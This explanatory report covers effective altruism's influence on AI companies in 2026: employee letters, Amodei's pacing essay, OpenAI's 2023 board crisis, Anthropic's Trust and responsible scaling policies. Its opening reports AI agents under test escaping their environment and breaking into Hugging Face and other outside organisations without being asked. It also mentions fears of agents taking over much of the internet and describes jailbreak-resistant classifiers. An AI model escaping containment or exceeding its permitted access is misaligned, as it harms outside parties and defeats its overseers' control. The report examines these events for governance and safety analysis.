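On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Anthropic, Meta and Google each later disclosed that their own models had broken into outside organisations during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found three such cases. The Hugging Face break-in hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but it alarmed people because OpenAI had not asked its agents to do it.

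Employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, on 28 July 2026. They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than anyone could understand or control it. They said every company and country was under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for setting the pace of such research.

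The letter's signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this was a large part of the letter's success, because people could sign without agreeing that the time for a slowdown had come. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, missed this distinction and wrote that the signers had urged the government to slow AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote more accurately that they wanted the means to slow it if that ever became necessary.

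The letter had 1,171 signatures at one early count, and the programmer Simon Willison later recorded 1,324, about a hundred times as many as the 2024 letter. Most signers must have had no particular connection to effective altruism, since the movement has far fewer adherents at these companies by any available count. The signers did not all agree. One OpenAI researcher called the situation a "deadly race". Another, Joshua Achiam, wrote that he did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. AI employees also do not need EA to organise them. Earlier in 2026, nearly a thousand at Google and OpenAI signed a letter about the military's use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

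So many signers of *Pacing the Frontier* were company leaders that "staff pressure" is a slightly misleading description of it. Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter, which was easy because it was a request for government action and required nothing of the companies. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that the companies should also start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the companies increasingly agreed that a slowdown might be necessary, but none felt able to go first.

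### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Coxon resigned publicly on 8 September. He wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing towards AI that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how serious the risk was, and that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would behave responsibly. According to the version of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he called this an arrogant gamble for a private company to take. He asked other researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions.

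Coxon gave up money to speak out. He told Mills (2026), in the Axios interview *Scoop*, that he had left Anthropic without his shares. He had been there for four months and would have received his first shares after six, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. He said that he had not personally seen Anthropic compromise on safety. He did not accuse it of any particular lapse, and he rejects the word "whistleblower", but his testimony is useful evidence about what researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI fear and say in private.

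The reaction of people who stayed at Anthropic made the resignation hard for the company to dismiss. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Joe Benton, a former Olympiad teammate of Coxon's, had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. He said AI companies were underinvesting in safety (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). Robert O'Callahan, a Google engineer working on faster AI chips, later resigned because he thought AI was already moving too fast.

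On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that companies must improve AI more slowly. His reasons were that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

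Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where competition law might get in the way. Finally, the democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei did not want a halt, but he argued that an extra year or two would now be very useful. He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

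Other chief executives supported Amodei within hours. Altman agreed that companies needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators on the same terms, while Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*. Access for evaluators was Altman's only specific promise. Musk wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported. His later comment is close to rejecting the essay's main proposal.

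Coxon probably affected the timing of these events and certainly the size of their audience, but Amodei had already signed a letter about pacing in July, and Altman said the subject had dominated discussions at OpenAI for weeks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) notes that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed a coordinated slowdown. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but does not think the industry should set its own pace. A coordinated slowdown could benefit the leading company, though Amodei also had good reason to avoid the subject when he was about to seek investors.

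### Did effective altruists coordinate it?

The Stanford Review alleges that the whole sequence was "premeditated". It says effective altruists used the Hugging Face incident, the letter, the outside investigation of the incident and Coxon's resignation to build support for a government-imposed slowdown. It bases this on the timing of events and on personal and financial ties between the people involved.

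Many of the ties are real. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, disclosed that they gave the letter organisational support. The Review reports that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and was a director of Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors in the movement, until 2025. Encode's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is associated with Jaan Tallinn. The investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had worked for or taken money from EA organisations. The Review also lists much weaker links, including former girlfriends and roommates. Another is that Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which is better known for promoting technological progress than for effective altruism.

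The timing of Coxon's resignation shows preparation. The Wall Street Journal published its interview with him 18 minutes before he posted his thread. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three accounts shared the thread within 15 minutes, so somebody must have alerted them. They included the accounts of Encode's general counsel and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now publishes forecasts about AI. Coxon told his interviewer that he decided to leave on his own, that he then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that they helped spread what he said.

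There is good evidence that people connected to EA helped to organise the letter and publicise the resignation, but not that they planned the sequence of events. The Review cites no message, payment or shared plan that links one event to the next, and nobody in the movement arranged for OpenAI's agents to break into another company. Personal ties are weak evidence of a plot in a field this small. EA donors have paid for much of the independent research on dangerous AI behaviour, so almost any qualified group of investigators would have had similar connections. The field's dependence on their money gives these donors considerable influence, which they acquired openly over years.

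The obvious alternative explanation is that employees were frightened when AI agents broke into a real company. This fits most of what happened. On the day the letter appeared, Altman connected the incident with the need to slow down. Pachocki, as OpenAI's chief scientist, would have known what the company's agents had done without hearing it from a nonprofit. Two days before Coxon resigned, he wrote that nobody was prepared for the consequences of continued rapid progress and called for a coordinated slowdown, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*.

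This explanation fits the letter less well. The letter never mentions Hugging Face and is about automated AI research, which already worried many of the signers. Seven days would also be a short time to collect more than a thousand signatures at rival companies, so the organisers may well have started before the disclosure. If they did, the incident gave an existing campaign a much larger audience, and the organisers did not invent their concern to exploit the news.

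Some people also suspect that the companies encouraged the alarm to advertise their products or to win rules that favour large firms. thezvi replies that AI companies, and Anthropic especially, discourage current employees from talking publicly about extinction, and that the most worried ones keep resigning so that they can speak. This is a good argument against the idea that the companies scripted people like Coxon, but a weaker defence of Amodei, who can say what he likes and whose company may benefit from regulation.

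### Whether any company slowed down

The September statements did not immediately slow any company's research. Anthropic kept releasing models that autumn, including updates to its most advanced ones. The first real delay came on 28 September, when OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that, according to KTVU, its own researchers had raised. This may be the best example in 2026 of employees affecting a product decision, and it has no obvious connection to EA. The delay was short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

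Anthropic went further in late November, after its shares had begun trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the start of pretraining for its next one from November to January. Anthropic said it would use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to build computing systems that would better protect its models from theft. Amodei described the delays as costly and said no particular danger had prompted the change to the training date.

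Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found this so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. If, as he supposes, six more generations of Claude come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a dangerous level of AI, the waiting periods would add up to 84 days. That is probably an upper limit on the delay, because Anthropic's researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

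The later training date is more substantial. Anthropic departed from its plan and gave up about six weeks in a race where time is valuable, so one company did slow down. It is less clear that EA-affiliated staff were responsible. They had argued for caution for years, and Amodei had shared their outlook without adopting the label. But the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic's own break-ins and the faster pace of research had all come since the spring, and would have worried a company with no effective altruists in it. The staff probably made Amodei more receptive to these warning signs, and made it embarrassing for him to write an essay about slowing down and then do nothing.

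There is no public sign that Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI postponed training a model for similar reasons. Anthropic's measures are voluntary. Amodei writes that the company hopes to formalise them over time, but until it does, its management can drop them.

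## Seats on boards and trusts

A board of directors can dismiss a chief executive, which employees cannot do. People with ties to effective altruism have held this kind of formal power at two AI companies. Some sat on the board of OpenAI, which dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back five days later. Others served on the trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors, which has never attempted anything as drastic.

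### Who sat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company under the nonprofit to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled both. Its directors had a duty to the mission of ensuring that very powerful AI benefits humanity, and no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman had helped design this arrangement, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

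OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, its president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board, and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The board had nine directors at the start of the year, but three left and the others did not replace them. On a board of nine, the four directors who turned against Altman would have been a minority.

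Toner and McCauley both had documented ties to EA. Toner had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, which was also the main funder of her research centre. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky gave up the seat that came with Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. McCauley had been on the board of Effective Ventures, the British charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Sutskever had no comparable connection. D'Angelo was a director of Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's software company, but that business relationship is poor evidence of a shared philosophy.

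### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley voted to dismiss Altman and to remove Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples then or in the following days. They told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, of the decision only minutes before the announcement.

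Because the directors did not explain their decision, others were free to guess at the reason, and employees had nothing to weigh against their loyalty to Altman. Brockman resigned the same day, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them, so OpenAI's staff could threaten to leave without risking unemployment. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter saying they might go to Microsoft unless the board resigned. They also had money at stake, because they held equity in a company that investors valued at more than $80 billion.

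Sutskever signed the letter too, and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday 21 November the directors agreed to bring Altman back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board and D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. (TIME counts only three directors as having fired Altman, two of whom resigned, which seems to leave out Sutskever.)

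The directors had all the legal powers they needed, but no way to keep the company going if its staff quit and its main investor was ready to hire them.

### Was it an effective altruist coup?

Many people in Silicon Valley concluded that effective altruists had ousted Altman because he was developing AI too fast. If they were right, it would be the most dramatic known case of the movement using formal power over an AI company.

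The reasons that came out later mostly concerned Altman's honesty. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she co-wrote a paper comparing OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

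In testimony from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, made public in 2025, Sutskever said he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and much of his evidence came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. So the case against Altman came largely from two of his senior executives, neither of whom had any known tie to EA.

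The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated the dismissal for OpenAI's new board, blamed a breakdown in trust. According to OpenAI's summary in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The finding about Altman's conduct deserves some suspicion because OpenAI paid for the review and put him back on the board the day it announced the results. The finding about the old board's motive is more credible because it largely agrees with what the directors who fired him have said.

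Safety was still relevant. One of Toner's complaints was about safety processes, and a director who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe has more reason than most to mind when a chief executive misleads her about them. The best evidence for the coup theory is that, over the weekend after the vote, the directors discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put its leaders in charge of OpenAI. Sutskever testified about the discussions and said he had opposed the merger. But the talks took place after the dismissal, when OpenAI was at risk of falling apart, and they soon ended without a deal.

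Removing Altman took four of the board's six votes, and only Toner, McCauley, Sutskever and D'Angelo voted for it, so all four votes were needed. If Open Philanthropy had never acquired its seat in 2017, the dismissal might well have failed. EA-affiliated people therefore did use formal power to change a decision at a leading AI company, although the change lasted less than a week. The board was entitled to hold the vote, so "coup" is the wrong word for it, and nobody has produced evidence that the movement's leaders or donors planned the dismissal.

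The movement no longer had anyone on OpenAI's board, and much of the industry now regarded effective altruists as people who would wreck a company. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that companies' self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives and that governments had to step in.

### What OpenAI's restructuring left the nonprofit

In December 2024, OpenAI's leaders proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business but own shares in it. They backed down in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and had the power to challenge the plan. The version that took effect in October 2025 turned the business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%.

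On paper the Foundation kept a lot of power over safety. It appoints and can remove the company's directors. Its safety and security committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, can require changes to a model or stop its release. The agreement with Delaware obliges the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when they deal with safety and security. Directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the two.

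Mostly the same people sit on both boards, which weakens the Foundation's oversight of the company. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not also a director of the company, and the agreement required only one more within a year. If the Foundation wanted to replace the company's directors, most of its own board would have to vote to remove themselves from the company's board. The agreement may not be permanent. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

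None of the directors who joined after the crisis came from EA organisations. There is also no public evidence that Kolter's committee has ever blocked a release, or that it was responsible for the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How Anthropic's Trust works

During the crisis at OpenAI, investors and customers kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken to Anthropic while it was designing its structure, was less sure. She said "Yes, I think we could" when TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* raised the possibility of a repeat.

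Anthropic's directors answer to stockholders, unlike OpenAI's in 2023. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they may weigh the public's interests against profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter, whose directors felt obliged to accept Elon Musk's high offer. If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they might have had to consider more than the price. But Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not think this legal freedom was enough, because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. It therefore created a stockholder with no financial stake in the share price.

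That stockholder is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees, none with a financial stake in the company. It owns a single special share, called Class T, which lets the trustees elect and remove a certain number of directors. The share pays nothing, and the trustees cannot sell it or use it to vote on ordinary stockholder business. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, calls the arrangement Anthropic's main innovation on the standard public benefit corporation.

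Anthropic phased this power in gradually. It wrote an early version, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into its first investment documents in 2021, and created the Class T share after a funding round in 2023. The number of directors the Trust could elect then rose as time passed and the company raised more money, and was to reach a majority within four years at the latest. In December 2023 the Trust controlled one seat out of five. It has since filled seats as follows:

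- Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined in 2024.
- Reed Hastings, the chairman of Netflix, joined in May 2025, as the Los Angeles Times' *Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic* (2025) reported.
- Chris Liddell, an official in the first Trump White House, joined in February 2026.
- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined on 14 April 2026 and gave the Trust's appointees a majority, four seats out of seven.

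The business ethicist Ewan Kingston reviewed whether the Trust had really got the majority that Anthropic had promised by September 2027, and answered "Kinda". A later list of directors, from October 2026, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) no longer includes Kreps and shows one of the Trust's four seats as vacant. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by other stockholders. The Trust still had a majority of the seats, but loops notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties.

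As it prepared to go public, Anthropic told investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the Trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a digest of a news report carried by CTV, the trustees can fill three seats by themselves. They also nominate a seventh director, who could break a tie, but they need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. The founders will probably control that committee, according to the digest.

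Daniela Amodei sits on Anthropic's nominating committee, and the Trust is part of the reason she can. Nasdaq normally requires such committees to be independent of management, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder can choose most of the directors. Anthropic qualifies because of the Trust's power over the board, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report in The Standard. If Head Topics has the terms right, the Trust's formal right to choose a majority has helped put a founder on a committee where she can help block the director who would give the Trust's appointees an actual majority.

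The trustees also have a right to notice before Anthropic takes certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. This right does not include a veto, but it gives the trustees time to object or to replace directors who support such actions.

### How stockholders can overrule it

Anthropic has always described the Trust as an experiment and built in ways to change it. Normally the trustees would agree any amendment with the board or with the other stockholders. But under a "failsafe", a large enough majority of stockholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the Trust gained power.

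The Financial Times has reported that the threshold is 85%, which is plausible but unconfirmed for Anthropic as a public company. Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site, gives 75% for the period before November 2025 and describes that as one of two routes. An increase to 85% would fit the plan for thresholds that rise over time. However, loops found no override in the certificate of incorporation in force in October 2026, and inferred that it must be in the unpublished trust agreement. The prospectus cover gives no percentage, but it describes a new class of stock, Class E, which gives employees other than the co-founders a vote on "certain limited matters".

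Those matters seem to include the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading of the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. That would be a very different requirement from winning 85% of all stockholders' votes.

If the 85% threshold did apply, it might count every vote, including the 50.1% attached to the founders' special share. The founders would then hold roughly 61% of the total, because they also own about 22% of the ordinary voting shares. They could block any attempt to weaken the Trust, and would need about six in ten of the remaining votes to weaken it themselves. On either reading, the executives whom the trustees are supposed to check are the people best placed to remove the trustees' powers.

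### From effective altruists to establishment figures

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, though Anthropic (2026) adds that they do so "in consultation with Anthropic".

| Trustee | Served | Post on joining | Tie to EA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | since 2023 | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Former managing director of GiveWell |
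| Kanika Bahl | 2023 to about January 2026 | Head of the charity Evidence Action | GiveWell has funded her charity |
| Zachary Robinson | 2023 to about January 2026 | Interim head of Effective Ventures US | Now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 to 2024 | Founder of the Alignment Research Center | Former adviser to Open Philanthropy |
| Jason Matheny | 2023 | Head of the RAND Corporation | Open Philanthropy funded the Georgetown centre he founded |
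| Richard Fontaine | since 2025 | Head of the Center for a New American Security | Open Philanthropy has funded his think tank |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | since January 2026 | Head of the Carnegie Endowment | None known |
| Ben Bernanke | since 2026 | Former chair of the Federal Reserve | None known |
| Christopher Stubbs | since October 2026 | Physicist and former dean at Harvard | None known |

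Published lists of trustees conflict, mainly because reporters have repeated Anthropic's description of a five-member body when some seats were empty. The Los Angeles Times did so in May 2025, when only Shah, Bahl and Robinson were serving. In October 2026, CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* named Stubbs, Bernanke and Fontaine. Shah was still chair that month, and the company had announced Cuéllar in January, so the Trust again had five members.

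All five original trustees had some connection to effective altruism. TheWrap counted "at least two", Christiano and Robinson, which is fair if the count covers only people active in the movement. The other three had worked for, or taken money from, organisations close to it. None of the present trustees runs an EA organisation, and the only strong link left is Shah's past work at GiveWell.

When people with EA ties filled the Trust, it could elect only one or two of the five directors. By the time its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, Robinson and Bahl had left the Trust. Anthropic said only that their terms had ended. The company was about to go public, and the White House was attacking it that year over its EA connections, so it had an obvious reason to prefer a former central banker to the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. But there is no direct evidence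 that this is why they left.

The EA-affiliated trustees also did not use their votes to put AI safety specialists on the board. Shah thanked Bahl and Robinson for their part in appointing Kreps and Hastings, both successful technology executives. He said the trustees wanted Hastings for his leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society. Mowshowitz concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. He was writing about the current trustees, but his conclusion also fits their predecessors' choices quite well.

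### What the Trust has changed

The most concrete decision linked to the Trust is the limited release of Mythos, a powerful model that Anthropic at first offered only to selected organisations in 2026. The trustees reportedly encouraged the company to restrict it. If so, they had input into an important decision, but they changed it only if Anthropic would otherwise have released the model more widely, and no public evidence shows that management wanted to.

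When a critic questioned Anthropic's record, Amodei credited the company with the delay, including it in a list of costly choices Anthropic had made for the sake of safety or principle. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that the choices were costly but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. The trustees may have been pushing for something the company was already willing to do.

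Choosing directors is the only thing the Trust is known to have done. Among its appointees, Hastings is the lead independent director, and Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's safety and risk committee. Outsiders do not know whether any appointee has voted against the Amodeis. Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, seven weeks before the Trust's appointees became a majority, so they could not have outvoted the rest of the board on it. But the new majority had not restored the old commitment to pause by November, when a group of prominent critics attacked the company for dropping it, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*.

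### Is the Trust powerless?

Critics can make a strong case that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has little power over the company. The Trust does not set strategy, and a company spokesperson confirmed to TheWrap in 2023 that it cannot dismiss Amodei or any other employee. The directors it elects have duties to stockholders as well as to the mission. The company has a say in who becomes a trustee, and a committee that includes a founder may control the decisive board seat. The founders can take away the trustees' powers if enough employees agree. Fortune describes a supermajority's ability to end the Trust as a "kill switch". In three years the trustees have not publicly opposed anything Anthropic wanted to do.

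The Trust acts through the board, which has powers the Trust lacks. According to Anthropic's own explanation of the Trust, directors select and oversee the chief executive. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* is right that the trustees cannot directly fire Amodei, but directors they appointed could, and an executive who knows this may behave differently even if nobody threatens him. Using the kill switch would also be embarrassing, because Anthropic would have to explain to customers, regulators and its own safety researchers why it was taking power away from the body it had created to restrain it.

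This reply assumes that the trustees can fill all four of their seats with people willing to defy the founders. If the nominating committee can reject the fourth nominee, the threat is much weaker. The events at OpenAI suggest another problem. Its employees had no vote, but they reversed the board's decision in five days by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right about the prospectus, Anthropic's employees could side with their chief executive without resigning.

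The Trust would matter most if the founders disagreed with each other or left. If no majority of the seven can agree how to vote their special share, the share is generally voted in line with ordinary stockholders, according to Libnanews, drawing on the final prospectus. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day period begins, after which the company takes the share back without payment. The Trust would keep its seats, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. So the trustees may eventually become powerful, but if AI develops as fast as Amodei fears, the decisions they were meant to oversee could be made before then.

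For now the founders matter more than the trustees, including for EA's influence on the company. Three of the seven founders who control the special share have signed the 10% pledge. Ben Mann, who has called himself an effective altruist, is not among the seven, although people often call him a co-founder, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If effective altruist ideas affect an Anthropic decision about releasing a dangerous model in the next few years, it will probably be because the founders hold them rather than because a trustee insisted.

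## Safety policies and outside testing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the rules its staff follow when a new model looks dangerous. People with ties to effective altruism developed the idea behind the policy, and most other leading developers have since published their own frontier safety policies. These policies may be the movement's widest influence on how AI companies work, though the companies can rewrite them at any time.

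### From a proposal to company rules

In 2023 a team called ARC Evals tested whether AI models could do dangerous things. It was part of the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit Paul Christiano founded, until that December, when it became a separate nonprofit, METR. Holden Karnofsky worked with the team to develop and pitch a new kind of company policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published in September, sets out the idea and credits Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language.

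Under such a policy, a company decides in advance which abilities would make a model too dangerous to handle with its current protections. It then tests its models for early signs of those abilities. If it finds them, it has to improve its protections, and if it can't do so quickly, it has to stop making its models more capable until it can. METR also wanted companies to let outsiders check that they were following the policy.

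Both people who wanted a moratorium on AI and people who thought it was too early to worry could support the idea, because development would stop only if the tests found a danger. This depends on the tests being accurate, which METR admitted nobody could yet guarantee. METR also expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, but hoped they would give companies and governments practice for regulation.

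Anthropic published the first such policy the same month. The company was easy to persuade, since Christiano became one of its first trustees that year and Karnofsky was married to its president. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. GovAI counts 11 companies that have adopted similar policies since Anthropic did, and notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

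Personal ties can't explain most of those 11 adoptions. Governments were also pushing companies to adopt these policies. Michelle Donelan, then the UK's technology secretary, discussed responsible scaling in a 2023 speech. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments they would publish such policies. EA-affiliated people supplied the idea and had close ties to the first company to use it, but governments deserve much of the credit for its spread.

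### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

The best evidence that Anthropic's policy changed what the company did is its handling of Claude Opus 4, a model it released in May 2025.

Anthropic had sorted its protections into "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs. One threshold for requiring ASL-3 protections was whether a model could give real help to someone with only basic training in making a biological or chemical weapon. These protections cover both misuse and theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that testers found Opus 4 might be able to help novices build bioweapons. Anthropic could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections.

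The main protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. They had to withstand jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its computers, which would slow anyone trying to steal the model's weights because they are very large files.

Karnofsky (2026) says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the policy. Researchers had to prioritize the classifiers, engineers had to build them into products, and other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked. Many of them were busy with other things. The policy made it common knowledge that the company's leaders had publicly set this goal, which made the work harder to put off.

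That is unusually specific evidence that the policy changed a decision, because Karnofsky explains how the policy worked and what would have happened without it. But he helped invent the policy, and even he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort. He also has mixed feelings about the security work, because he worries that Anthropic may have neglected more ordinary protections by concentrating on the weights.

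The threshold also proved hard to interpret. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite a well-funded randomised trial. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone", where a company can neither show that its model is safe nor persuade anyone else that it is dangerous.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4, the next level up, by the time it reached ASL-3, but it later dropped that promise. When Obsolete asked why it had not defined ASL-4, a spokesperson said that an October 2024 revision had replaced the 2023 policy. The company later added that its current policy contained thresholds for ASL-4, but it had not published the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised.

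### Why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a much more important promise, to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the policy's next thresholds within two years, and most people took the policy to mean that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky, who led the revision, saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, potentially for years.

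Karnofsky thought a pause by one company would probably backfire. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity, and Anthropic would look alarmist because the grey zone would leave it with too little evidence to convince governments. The prospect of a pause also put staff under enormous pressure to find that models were still below the thresholds. Karnofsky does not think they made any unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt the pressure himself.

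Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, had already compared these policies to the first version of a product, which a company releases early and then improves. He now prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and says a voluntary pause was never a core aim of the original idea. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave *Time* a simpler reason for dropping the promise to pause, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

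In place of the commitment, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals it does not consider binding. It kept the ASL-3 protections, but the stronger security measures are now recommendations for the whole industry.

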